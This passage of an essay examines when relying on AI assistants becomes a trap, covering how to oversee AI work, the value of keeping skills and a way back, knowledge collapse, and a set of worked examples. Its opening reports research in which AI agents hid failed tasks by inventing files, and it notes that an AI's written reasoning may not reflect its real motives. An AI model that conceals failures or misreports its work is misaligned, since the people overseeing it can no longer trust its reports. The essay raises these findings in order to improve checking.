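A checker also needs to see what the AI actually did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for instance by inventing a file they were supposed to find. A checker that reads only the final report could easily miss this, so Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing the agent's account with the raw record of its actions. For the email assistant, that could mean checking its monthly summary against the bank statement, which takes little financial skill.

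### Overseeing experts through rules

Courts and legislatures oversee government agencies that know far more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that people could learn from this how to oversee AI. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a pollutant is too high can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, rather than ones it made up afterwards. In the US, Congress must also give an agency a clear principle to follow, and must be explicit if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance.

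Part of this applies well to the person in the email story. They could tell the assistant to ask before it spends more than $500 or cancels anything, and the rule would protect them even if they understood little about the rest of its work.

Asking for reasons is less dependable. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to understand an AI's reasons for acting better than anyone can understand an official's. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an AI's written reasoning sometimes doesn't reflect what drove its actions. Judges also have help that users lack. A company that challenges a pollution limit will hire experts to tell the court where the agency went wrong. And an agency can follow every procedure and still set the limit too high.

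### Supervision as a skill of its own

Heydari allows that people who stop doing a task might get better at supervising it. A swimming coach, for example, can spot a flaw in someone's stroke long after losing the ability to swim fast. If judging a task is a separate skill from doing it, delegating to an AI gives people plenty of chances to practice judging.

However, most swimming coaches used to swim themselves. One senior engineer at Anthropic said they knew what a right answer should look like because they had learned to write software "the hard way", and that they would worry more if they were starting out now. The first generation to supervise AI may do it well because of skills that the next generation never acquires.

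Supervisors also need feedback to improve, and someone who misses a mistake usually doesn't find out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output. A user who catches four out of 20 learns, before a real mistake does damage, that they are missing most of them. They also suggest that people write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Both methods measure or exercise judgment directly, but they take effort, and planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant.

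In some work, human judgment may not be worth preserving. Heydari cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI is better, people may be overruling it when they shouldn't.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest reply is that some work comes with a proof that a computer can check. Someone writes the mathematical proof in a formal language, and a fairly simple program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Checking a proof this way doesn't require the ability to find one. A person who could never have found the proof, and couldn't follow it, can be sure that the result is true without trusting the AI that found it, because a false proof would fail the check. Tomašev and colleagues call this "trustless" delegation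 and note that it also works for software, where a proof can show that a program meets its specification.

This spares people from judging the proof, but they still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no names out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. Reading a specification takes much less skill than writing the program, but it takes some, and the person who asked for the work is the one who knows what they wanted.

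Nobody could write a specification for most of the tasks in the email story. A computer could prove that the assistant will never spend more than the bank balance, but not that a reply to a grieving friend is kind, because nobody knows how to define kindness precisely enough.

### Goals that have no outside standard

Results, rival AIs and proofs can help someone judge whether an AI has achieved a goal, but not whether the goal was worth having. Suppose the person in the email story asks the assistant to plan the next five years of their career. They could ask a rival assistant whether the plan is likely to get them promoted, and in five years they would know if it had, but neither check would help them judge whether they should have wanted the promotion.

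Neither a meal nor a career plan can be checked against an outside standard, but a diner can still judge the meal because people need no practice to know whether they are enjoying their food. Most people work out what they want from a career by making choices and finding out which ones they regret. If an assistant has made most of those choices for years, the person has less experience of their own to judge its plan by. They could ask their friends, but the friends may have got their ideas about careers from the same assistant.

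## Not being able to go back

Someone who can see that an AI assistant is managing their career badly also needs to be able to take the decisions back. If they can do that within a few weeks, having delegated too much is an ordinary mistake, but otherwise they may have to live with it for decades.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Few changes are completely irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the effects of a choice would fade if people stopped causing them and how much people could undo them by trying. Someone may start checking their bank balance again within days of switching off an AI assistant. A friendship that lapsed because the assistant buried the friend's messages won't recover by itself, but an apology might save it.

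We can therefore measure irreversibility by the money, effort and time it takes to return, plus whatever goes wrong in the meantime. These rough examples show how much the answer depends on who wants to go back:

| Who wants to go back | What they have to do | Who can help | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who stopped budgeting | Learn it again or pay an accountant | Millions of people who still do it | Weeks |
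| A firm that stopped training engineers | Hire engineers from elsewhere or train its own | Other firms, if they kept training people | Months if it can hire, a decade or more if it can't |
| A society in which nobody kept the skill | Work it out again from old records | Nobody | Possibly decades |

A society that has delegated a great deal to AI may still be able to go back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only once people have no realistic way to restore it. People haven't reached that point if they can still replace an AI system and their institutions can still revise its role. The AI's owners could also prevent a return, even if everyone else remembered how to do the work.

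### What it is worth to be able to return

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of someone deciding whether to preserve a forest or clear it for farmland. They know what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic information. If they wait, they may learn more and can still clear the forest later, but once they clear it, they can't reverse the decision.

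Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the expected gain from waiting to learn more. It differs from the option value of Ithaca's trains, which came from being able to use them in a blizzard.

Delegation can involve the same choice. Suppose a person can delegate everything this year, for a payoff of 10, or do some of the work to keep their skill, for a payoff of 7. Next year, delegation has a 70% chance of yielding 10 again and a 30% chance of going badly and yielding −20. Once they find out which, they can do the work themselves for a payoff of 5 if they have kept their skill.

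| Choice this year | This year | Next year, if delegation goes well | Next year, if it goes badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate everything, with a way back | 10 | 10 | 5 | 18.5 |
| Delegate everything, with no way back | 10 | 10 | −20 | 11 |
| Keep the skill | 7 | 10 | 5 | 15.5 |

The first total, for example, is 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5. Delegating everything scores 3 more than keeping the skill if the person can go back, and 4.5 less if they can't. The two cases are otherwise the same, so irreversibility alone reverses the ranking.

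Most real cases fall between these two. If going back lowers the payoff by *c*, delegating everything is worth 18.5 − 0.3*c*, which is more than 15.5 as long as *c* is below 10. Someone who would need a hard month to relearn the work might still be right to delegate all of it. If *c* is 25 or more, going back is no better than putting up with the bad result.

Whether to keep a skill also depends on how likely delegation is to go badly. For someone who couldn't regain the skill, keeping it leaves them 3 worse off this year but 25 better off next year if delegation goes badly, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 12%. Someone who is 95% sure that delegation will keep going well can sensibly give up the skill permanently.

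Part of the value of keeping the skill depends on learning how delegation has turned out before choosing again. Without that information, the person would expect delegation to yield only 1 next year, so they would do the work themselves, for a total of 12. Finding out first raises the total to 15.5, so the quasi-option value is 3.5. The OECD notes that waiting has no such value if people learn nothing from it.

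This reasoning compares only averages, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) show this separation in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They also conclude that the case for flexibility usually holds when people choose an amount, such as how much to delegate, rather than all or nothing, which had been disputed. So the more someone expects to learn about an AI, the more reason they normally have to start with a level of delegation they can change.

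Quasi-option value isn't always large. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before deciding was worth more than 75% of what people would pay on average.

### Relearning an old skill

People who have lost a skill rarely have to start from nothing. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables faster than he had first learned them. Someone who wrote their own emails for twenty years before handing the job to AI will probably be able to do it again within days.

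But they may find it harder to get the time back. If the person in the email story used the hours they saved to take on a second job, they would have to give up that job or their evenings to run their own affairs again. Going back gets harder as they build more of their life around the assistant, even if they remember how to do everything themselves.

Some abilities could also be much harder to rebuild than to keep. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a person's capacity to adapt to new problems, *z*, which runs from 0 to 1. If *s* is how much they explore for themselves, treated here as a share of their time, the capacity changes at the rate

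η*sz*^γ(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*

The first part is what they gain by exploring, at a speed set by η, and the second is what they lose when they don't, at a speed set by ρ. If γ is above 1, people with more capacity build it more easily.

Suppose η is 1, ρ is 0.25 and γ is 2. Someone who explores 60% of the time can keep a capacity of 0.79. If they cut this to 40%, their capacity shrinks toward zero. Returning to 60% restores it only if their capacity is still above 0.21. If it has fallen to 0.1, they have to explore about 74% of the time for it to start growing.

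We don't know whether people's abilities behave like this. Few adults lose a skill as completely as is possible in the model, and Ebbinghaus's result suggests that something usually remains. When relearning is slow, though, the harm falls on the person who delegated, so it is an internality.

### A missing generation of trainees

A firm can lose a skill even if none of its workers forgets anything, because workers retire. It keeps the skill only if younger people learn it from them first.

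*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how knowledge can fail to pass from experts to novices. Experts have tacit knowledge, practical know-how they can't fully put into words. Novices pick it up by working beside them and doing their routine tasks. Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. The most they can offer an expert is to work without pay.

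When machines take over some routine tasks, output rises at once. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices end up with worse teachers. They learn less and later have less to teach their own novices. This can slow economic growth for generations, even if the number of entry-level jobs never falls.

The harm is an externality, because an expert who replaces a novice with a machine compares only their work and ignores the loss to the novice and to everyone the novice would have gone on to teach. Ide also describes how automation could spread knowledge faster, by saving experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices than before. But Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better.

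That evidence comes mostly from hiring. Catrinescu reports US payroll data showing that by June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with other occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The cause is still disputed, and the European Central Bank attributes most of the weak youth employment in the euro area to a slowing economy.

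Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes the result as a coordination failure. A firm that hires fewer juniors saves money now and can hire experienced people from its rivals later. But if its rivals do the same, in fifteen years none of them will find experienced people to hire. A firm that kept training juniors would pay for training that partly benefits its competitors, because many of the juniors would leave.

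The damage may also be hard to notice until it is advanced. In Catrinescu's simulation of a firm that adopts AI, output doesn't suffer until 2032, when the firm first has fewer senior staff than it needs. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI can't do falls by 41% to 79% over the same years. A manager who watched only output would see little reason to worry while the firm lost its ability to operate without the AI.

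These dates depend on untested assumptions, above all that people develop senior judgment only through unassisted work with real consequences. In the simulation, a firm can keep producing senior staff by giving juniors some of the work that AI can't do and making them answerable for it.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

A society may not always be able to recover a lost skill from books. For a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories. They found that much of the work relied on judgment people had acquired by designing and testing weapons alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and a generation passed without new designers, the weapons would be partly uninvented.

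Something similar happened with Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The US stopped making it in 1989 and later needed more. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies, the government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. This delayed the warheads' refurbishment by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

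When engineers rebuilt the process, the new material didn't come out right. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern methods removed. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, so even thorough notes from them might have left it out.

The US recovered Fogbank, and the cost was small for a government that badly wanted it. A society that needed to recover thousands of skills at once would find it harder. The agency that failed to keep records of Fogbank also paid to recover it. But when a whole profession lets its know-how die out, the people who need it may not have been born yet, so most of the harm falls on others.

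### When nobody adds to shared knowledge

A society might also stop producing the general knowledge that makes any particular advice useful. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) calls the extreme case knowledge collapse.

Their model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case and is worthless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. People who work on their own problems add to both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and also learns something that could help many other programmers. The programmer does it for the repair. The contribution to general knowledge is an externality, which people ignore because each person's share is so tiny.

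The AI in the model gives good advice about individual cases. This makes people's own effort less rewarding, because the AI already tells them much of what they would have found out. They try less hard and still make better decisions at first. But they also add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. If *V* is society's uncertainty about general matters and *E* is everyone's combined effort, uncertainty in the next period is

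1 ÷ (1/*V* + λ*E*) + Σ²

λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is the uncertainty that change adds. The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is 1/*V*. If nobody makes any effort, uncertainty grows by Σ² every period and *X* shrinks toward zero.

Less general knowledge makes effort even less rewarding, so a decline in knowledge can cause further decline. Whether it does depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward shrinks. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, ε. If ε is 4, a 1% smaller reward leads to about 4% less effort.

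When the stock of knowledge *X* is small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2. A small stock therefore grows again if the elasticity ε is below 4, but can dwindle to nothing if ε is above 4. For example, if *X* halves, keeping it steady takes a quarter as much effort as before. People cut their effort to half if ε is 2, and to an eighth if ε is 6.

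Below that line, society always keeps some general knowledge, though less as the AI's advice improves. Above it, society can end up with either a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts from. Better advice raises the tipping point. Once the advice passes a critical accuracy, general knowledge collapses from any starting point, and people can't make use of the excellent advice they get about their own cases.

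Better AI therefore helps society only up to a point, and that point is uncomfortably close to the critical accuracy, the level that ruins society. In very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy to the critical one approaches ε/(1 + ε), which is more than 80% whenever collapse is a stable outcome.

Acemoglu and colleagues also work out how a society could recover. A government would first withhold the AI's advice so that people had to learn for themselves, and later allow it again with a cap on its accuracy. But this works only if enough general knowledge remains. The model has a tipping point even without AI, and a society whose knowledge has fallen below that point keeps losing knowledge after switching the AI off.

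### Criticisms of the collapse model

The best evidence for the first part of this process comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. It received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to Catrinescu. The decline began before ChatGPT was released and accelerated afterward. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that programmers may still be solving problems in private chats and company documents, so knowledge may have become less public without shrinking.

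They also note that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It probably varies a lot from person to person. Doctors and engineers have licenses and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when an AI gives good answers, while someone with no such reason may stop as soon as the AI is good enough.

Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. If AI adds enough, the stock of knowledge could grow even as people put in less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues considered a simple case in which machines add a fixed amount of knowledge each period. Society then ends up with a little general knowledge instead of none, but better AI advice still reduces that knowledge. The objection is strongest in fields such as mathematics,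 where AI now proves new theorems and a computer can check them, and weaker where nobody can quickly tell whether an AI's discovery is real.

AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's quick fix into clear instructions for others. In the model, better sharing always helps. Kallel and El Louadi prefer this remedy to limiting AI's accuracy, since no company wants to make its product worse and countries would struggle to enforce a common limit.

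In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns only to solve their own problems. Real societies have older experts who teach, correct and write things down because they care about their students or their field. If even a few keep doing this however capable the AI is, knowledge never falls to zero.

This is a good objection to the idea of total collapse, but it doesn't rule out a society with very little general knowledge. How much remains depends on how many such people there are. Older experts were once juniors with teachers, so Robbins's safeguard could disappear a generation after firms stop training people.

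### Whether anyone needs a way back

Many irreversible changes are welcome. Population growth made it impossible to return to foraging, and few people alive today want to. MacKenzie and Spinardi's readers might welcome it if the world forgot how to design nuclear weapons. Irreversibility makes a bad outcome worse, but it doesn't harm someone who will never want to return.

Keeping options open can also be a mistake. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and can mean missing the chance to act. A small firm that refuses AI to protect its workers' skills might go bankrupt, which is also irreversible, and its workers would then lose both their jobs and the practice that maintains their skills.

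A more hopeful reply is that AI will make it easier to return, because it can teach the skills it replaced. In the two-period example, delegating everything becomes the better choice once a tutor lowers the cost of returning below 10. Brookings doubts that AI tutoring will help most learners, since students mostly ask AI for answers and companies have little reason to refuse them. But someone who has decided to manage their own budget again wants to learn how, so they are more likely to ask for explanations.

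An AI tutor may be least useful when people most need to relearn how to work without AI. It can't teach them if it is unavailable, and if they want to go back because its advice has become unreliable, they have reason to doubt its lessons too. Another company's AI might help, unless it has the same faults. AI could also record experts' habits before they retire, but a record of what the experts knew would not be enough in a case like Fogbank.

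As with farming, perhaps most people don't need to keep a skill if someone else does. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and began again in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. Restarting was fairly easy because others had kept the skill, including teachers at the US Merchant Marine Academy.

This is the strongest reply, and it shows that society usually needn't worry when an individual loses a skill. But farmers stay in practice because people pay them for food every day. If an AI does a job better and more cheaply than any human, nobody will pay a human to do it, so somebody has to pay people just to keep the skill.

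### What it costs to keep people in practice

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, a firm can keep an employee in practice by giving them some of the work its AI usually does better, but the firm then produces less that day.

Suppose the AI produces 100 units a day and an employee working alone produces 60. If the employee works without the AI one day in ten to stay in practice, the firm loses about 4 units a day on average. When the AI fails, an employee who has stayed in practice produces 60 units a day, while one who is out of practice produces only 20. Practice therefore saves 40 units on each day the AI fails, so it raises total output if the AI fails on more than about one day in ten.

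Now suppose the AI gets more reliable and fails on 5% of days instead of 20%. The practice is now worth 2 units a day instead of 8, but still costs about 4. On these figures, the firm is right to stop paying for it, even though its employees will be unprepared for the few failures that remain. But practice can be worth paying for even when failures are rare, if they are serious enough. If each failure did 200 units of damage when employees were unprepared, the practice would be worth 10 units a day.

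Rarer failures may also make people harder to train. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, workers learn best from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. If it never fails, they have no reason to stay ready. A more reliable AI can therefore give the firm less reason to keep workers in practice and give workers fewer chances to learn.

The firm also has to worry that its employees will take their skills elsewhere. In the model, when workers can't easily leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When workers can leave and care about their future skills, firms use practice to attract them. Firms may then give more of it to people who are already good, which would do little for the missing generation of trainees. If workers can leave but care only slightly about their future skills, the firm invests even less in those skills than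 it would if they couldn't leave.

Some kinds of practice take little time. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, which probably takes minutes. Other employers make people handle a minimum number of cases before giving them access to AI. The person in the email story could do one month's budget by hand each year, which would take an afternoon.

Keeping enough surgeons or engineers able to work without AI would be far more expensive. Much of the benefit would go to other employers and to people not yet born, so firms would do less of it than society needs. Governments could pay for the rest, as they already pay army reservists to train for wars that may never happen.

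## Applying the three conditions together

Paying people to stay in practice is worthwhile only if losing the skill would leave someone worse off. People give up skills and judgment even in arrangements that serve them well, so neither the difficulty of going back nor users' inability to judge the AI shows that anyone would be worse off.

### What makes an outcome regrettable and what makes it worse

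A condition is necessary if no outcome can be regrettable without it, and sufficient if it makes an outcome regrettable by itself.

Reliance can be hard to reverse without being harmful. Most shoppers would need years to learn to grow all their own food, and they are no worse off for it. A bad outcome can also be easy to reverse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. But service got worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far. Klarna had probably delegated too much, but it could see the problem and still find people to hire.

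Losing the ability to judge isn't sufficient for a trap either, since patients mostly do well with doctors they can't judge. It also isn't necessary, because people can knowingly make themselves worse off, as the self-torturer does despite knowing exactly how much the highest settings hurt.

Harm to one's later self needs more care, because an internality, where a person overlooks such harm, doesn't always leave them worse off overall. Full delegation was still the best outcome with the assistant whose help depended only slightly on the user's skill. People can also become worse off without an internality. The self-torturer, for example, can end up in agony without one.

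What the bad outcomes have in common is a net loss. The person ends up clearly worse off, counting all the gains and costs along the way, than at a stopping point they could have kept. A net loss is both necessary and sufficient, but only because that is what "regrettable" means here. The other two conditions affect how large the loss becomes. If it continues at a steady rate until the person is back at the better arrangement, the total is

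monthly shortfall × (months until they notice + months it takes to go back)

In the email story, full delegation left the person $50 a month below their best stopping point. If they notice after three months and need one more to take the tasks back, they lose $200. If they notice only after three years and still need one month to take the tasks back, they lose $1,850. If they notice after three months but need three years to relearn the work, they lose $1,950. If the shortfall is zero, they lose nothing, however little they understand and however hard it would be to go back.

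A net loss makes the outcome bad, lost judgment keeps people from noticing it, and irreversibility makes it last. These conditions are easy to mistake for a single problem because one fading skill can increase all three at once.

People can also get worse results without noticing, even if they haven't lost any skill. Catrinescu describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, who gave 3,132 people questions that the AI would almost always get wrong. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. Yet average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Most AI advice is far better than this, so the error rates are little guide to everyday use, but the experiments show that feeling sure is a poor sign that delegation is going well.

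### Why judgment and a way back need each other

In the earlier two-period example, someone who delegates everything can expect a total of 18.5 if after a year they can tell how it has gone and can still do the work themselves. If they can still do the work but can't tell how delegating has gone, continuing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, while doing the work themselves is worth 5. They therefore take the work back, which lowers the expected total to 15, even though most of the time delegating had been working.

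| | Can go back | Can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell how delegation has gone | 18.5 | 11 |
| Can't tell | 15 | 11 |

Being able to go back is worth 4 on its own. Being able to tell is worth nothing on its own, but it adds 3.5 for someone who can go back, so having both is worth 7.5.

Even the 15 is optimistic, because it assumes the person knows there is a 30% chance that delegation has gone badly. Anyone who puts the chance below one in six will continue and get 11 on average, just like someone with no way back. People who miss an AI's mistakes tend to think it makes few of them. So someone who has lost the judgment to spot those mistakes may get no benefit from a way back that is still open.

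An imperfect check helps only if it catches enough of the cases where delegation has gone badly. Suppose it gives no false alarms and catches a share *d* of those cases. Someone who keeps delegating unless the check raises an alarm gets a total of 11 + 7.5*d*. *d* must be above 53% for this to beat taking the work back regardless of the check. With *d* at 80%, the total is 17.

The same interaction affects whether a skill is worth preserving. For someone who couldn't relearn the work, keeping the skill raises the result from 11 to 15.5 if they will be able to tell how delegation has gone, but only to 12 if they won't. An employer that pays people to stay in practice therefore wastes much of the money if nobody will know when their skills are needed.

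### Giving up the details and keeping the goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can be in control of their lives without controlling the AI or each step of its work.

Whether relying on AI is a trap depends a lot on which goals people can still achieve. Someone going on holiday might take a certain road to the airport to catch a flight. If the road is blocked, they can take another road or book a later flight. They have lost control of a lower-level goal but can still achieve the higher-level one, which is to have a holiday. If they insist on the original road, they may lose the holiday too.

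Losses can also spread upward. In another of their examples, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Even with five flooded, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got the passengers to New York, after a delay and some discomfort from the cold.

In the email story, the person can let the assistant word routine replies and still keep their friends. Letting it rank their messages is riskier, because they may not find out that a friendship needs attention.

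Chin and colleagues consider delegation harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person needs the lost skill only in limited situations. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can buy matches, which makes them better at lighting fires than people who had only sticks. Chin and colleagues argue that neither requirement was met in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the AI assistant was removed without warning. This is correct, but Liu and colleagues designed the experiments so that neither would be met.

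These ideas refine all three conditions. We should look for a net loss in the goals a person cares about most, since losing control of a minor one may not matter. People judging a delegate's reliability have to consider whether it will be available as well as whether it is right. Because nobody can prevent every failure, Chin and colleagues recommend making sure people can recover when one happens.

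However, a skill that people rarely need can still be vital. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot switched off, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Airline pilots rarely need to fly by hand through such a failure, but when they do, everyone on board depends on their skill.

### Whether losing judgment is bad even when nothing goes wrong

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI that performs every task perfectly once people have told it what they want, and argues that people would still need to be able to question its work. If Yao is right, losing judgment matters even when there are no other losses for it to hide.

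In one of Yao's examples, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is as it is, and the applicant has no way to challenge it. Yao calls the underlying problem "capacity dissolution", in which good work keeps arriving while people lose the ability to explain, contest or correct it.

The example is persuasive, but the harm falls on the applicant, who didn't choose the system. The harm is therefore an externality, and the example doesn't show that losing judgment harms people who delegate their own affairs.

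Suppose two people have equally good lives and equally good AI assistants. Neither assistant ever does badly, but only one of the people could tell if theirs did. If the other person minds being unable to tell, that is a loss to them and already belongs in the calculation of net loss. If they don't mind, it is hard to say what they are missing. We don't usually think commuters are worse off for being unable to tell whether a bridge is sound, as long as it is.

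Some philosophers would disagree. Philip Pettit holds that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time, even if he is unlikely to. This argument applies better to the company that controls the assistant, which could change it overnight, than to an assistant that only tries to do what its user wants. But the disagreement is about what freedom is, so evidence about outcomes would not settle it.

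The case for people keeping their own judgment is much stronger when the AI chooses the goals. Yao's perfect AI only carries out goals that people give it. It could work out how to speed up a city's traffic, but greater accuracy wouldn't settle whether the city should prefer fast traffic, safe pedestrians or clean air. If the AI decided that too, "the results are good" might mean only that they met the AI's own standard. Losing the ability to judge how to reach a goal is bad mainly because it can hide problems, but people who can't judge goals have no standard of their own for saying that things have gone well.

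Yao's proposal, "delegation without abdication", would leave goals to people without requiring everyone to understand everything. People would have to be able to shape the system's goals, get reasons they can use, object and obtain a remedy, take part in the work, and fall back on something else if dependence became dangerous. They could divide these abilities among themselves, and the requirements would be stricter where more was at stake. Before introducing an AI system, an institution would ask what people will stop learning if it works. Often the loss is harmless. If it isn't, the institution might schedule regular manual practice and decide in advance what would prompt another review.

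The three conditions describe one person. Yao's main addition is to show that a group can supply the judgment and a way back from relying on AI when that person can't. For example, a patient doesn't need to understand a scan if they can reach a doctor who does and who can overrule the AI, which shifts some of the burden from individuals to institutions.

It also takes time, which is hardest on people who have little to spare. Yao acknowledges this and warns that institutions might misuse the argument to deny helpful AI to disabled or overworked people. The proposal is untested, and formal reviews can fail badly. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion whose slogan, written with an AI tool, struck many Koreans as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to the reports Chin and colleagues cite, seven people took part in a four-stage approval. Some signed without opening the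 attachments, and someone added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

### Eight cases

The table applies the conditions to whoever delegates, such as the shopper, the pilot or the doctor. The scores are judgments, not measurements. The fifth column shows whether the dependence is mutual.

| Case | Net loss to later self | Lost ability to judge | Hard to go back | Provider needs the user | Likely result |
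|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought food | No | Slightly | Yes, for one person | Yes | Beneficial specialization |
| Calculators | No | No | No | Hardly matters, since a calculator works after the sale | Beneficial specialization |
| Index funds | No, for most savers | Slightly | No | Yes, for fees | Beneficial specialization |
| Airline autopilots | No, if pilots keep training | Partly | Partly | Yes | Beneficial specialization, with practice |
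| AI coding by an expert | Probably not, while they review the code | Not at first | Weeks or months | Yes, as a paying customer | Beneficial specialization that could become a trap |
| AI coding by a beginner | Yes, if they want to program for a living | Never gained it | Years | Yes, as a paying customer | A trap for a future programmer, fine for a single small program |
| AI-assisted diagnosis | Unclear | Partly | Years, if training stops | Yes | Depends on training and on who checks the results |
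| Asking an AI what to value | No agreed way to measure it | Possibly completely | Unclear | Yes, but not for their judgment | Unclear |

Index funds show how little judgment a person may need. An index fund buys every company on a published list, so savers don't have to pick any. They can compare the fund's return with the index in a minute and can usually sell within days. But they rely on other investors to keep studying companies, much as shoppers rely on farmers.

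When the expert and the beginner use the same coding tool, how they use it matters as much as how much they know. Chin and colleagues cite a study of management consultants by Randazzo and colleagues. Consultants who gave the AI selected parts of a problem and made the judgments themselves got better at their own field. Those who handed over both the analysis and the checking learned nothing new about their field or about using AI.

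AI-assisted diagnosis is hard to score because the doctor may lose the skill, while the patient suffers if the AI is wrong. Patients could rarely judge a diagnosis even before AI, so the change for them is that their doctor may no longer be able to either. The evidence on this conflicts. Detection without AI fell among the Polish doctors but did not clearly fall among the Norwegian ones. Catrinescu adds that the Polish study's three months may have been too short for doctors to learn about growths they had missed. If learning about them would have made the doctors more careful, the fall was temporary.

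For an experienced doctor whose hospital tracks missed cancers and keeps the AI running, this is probably beneficial specialization. It is riskier for trainees, who may never learn to recognize an implausible result. Tomašev and colleagues note that close monitoring can make AI more expensive than a human in high-stakes work, so a hospital that seems to save a lot of money on AI may be checking it too little. Even a perfect diagnosis doesn't determine whether a patient should accept the risks of surgery for the chance of a few more years of life.

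That is partly a question about values, which make the last case the hardest. Someone who asks an AI for the best arguments for and against having children may end up better able to decide, while someone who asks it to decide and adopts its answer has delegated the choice. As with the contented delegator, we can't calculate a net loss without choosing whether to judge by the person's earlier or later values.

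It also isn't clear that they could go back. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social media site X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change remained after they returned to a chronological feed. In another study they cite, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in debates when it knew basic facts about the person it was debating. Political opinions aren't a person's deepest values, but these results suggest that someone who stops asking an AI won't automatically recover their earlier views. Such a shift can feel like an authentic change of mind to the person who undergoes it.

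However, people already get their values from parents, religions, books and friends, and an AI might introduce someone to better ones. Chin and colleagues sensibly suggest that organizations could let AI set minor goals that people can check quickly, but use it only as an adviser on major goals, whose faults may not show for years. Similarly, a person could let an AI choose a restaurant but only ask its opinion about a career.

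### Signs that appear before the end state

A person or firm that watches only its results with the AI will probably notice a trap too late. In Caosun and Aral's model, output rises at first even when AI later leaves people worse off, and Catrinescu finds the same pattern in a firm's savings on wages.

The simplest check is to do the task without AI from time to time. Airline pilots have to pass regular tests in a simulator. The person in the email story could write every reply without AI one day each quarter and compare the time and quality with the previous attempt, though that day's work would be slower. If they do badly, they can try again a few days later to see whether they were only rusty, but a low score alone doesn't mean that their reliance on AI is a trap.

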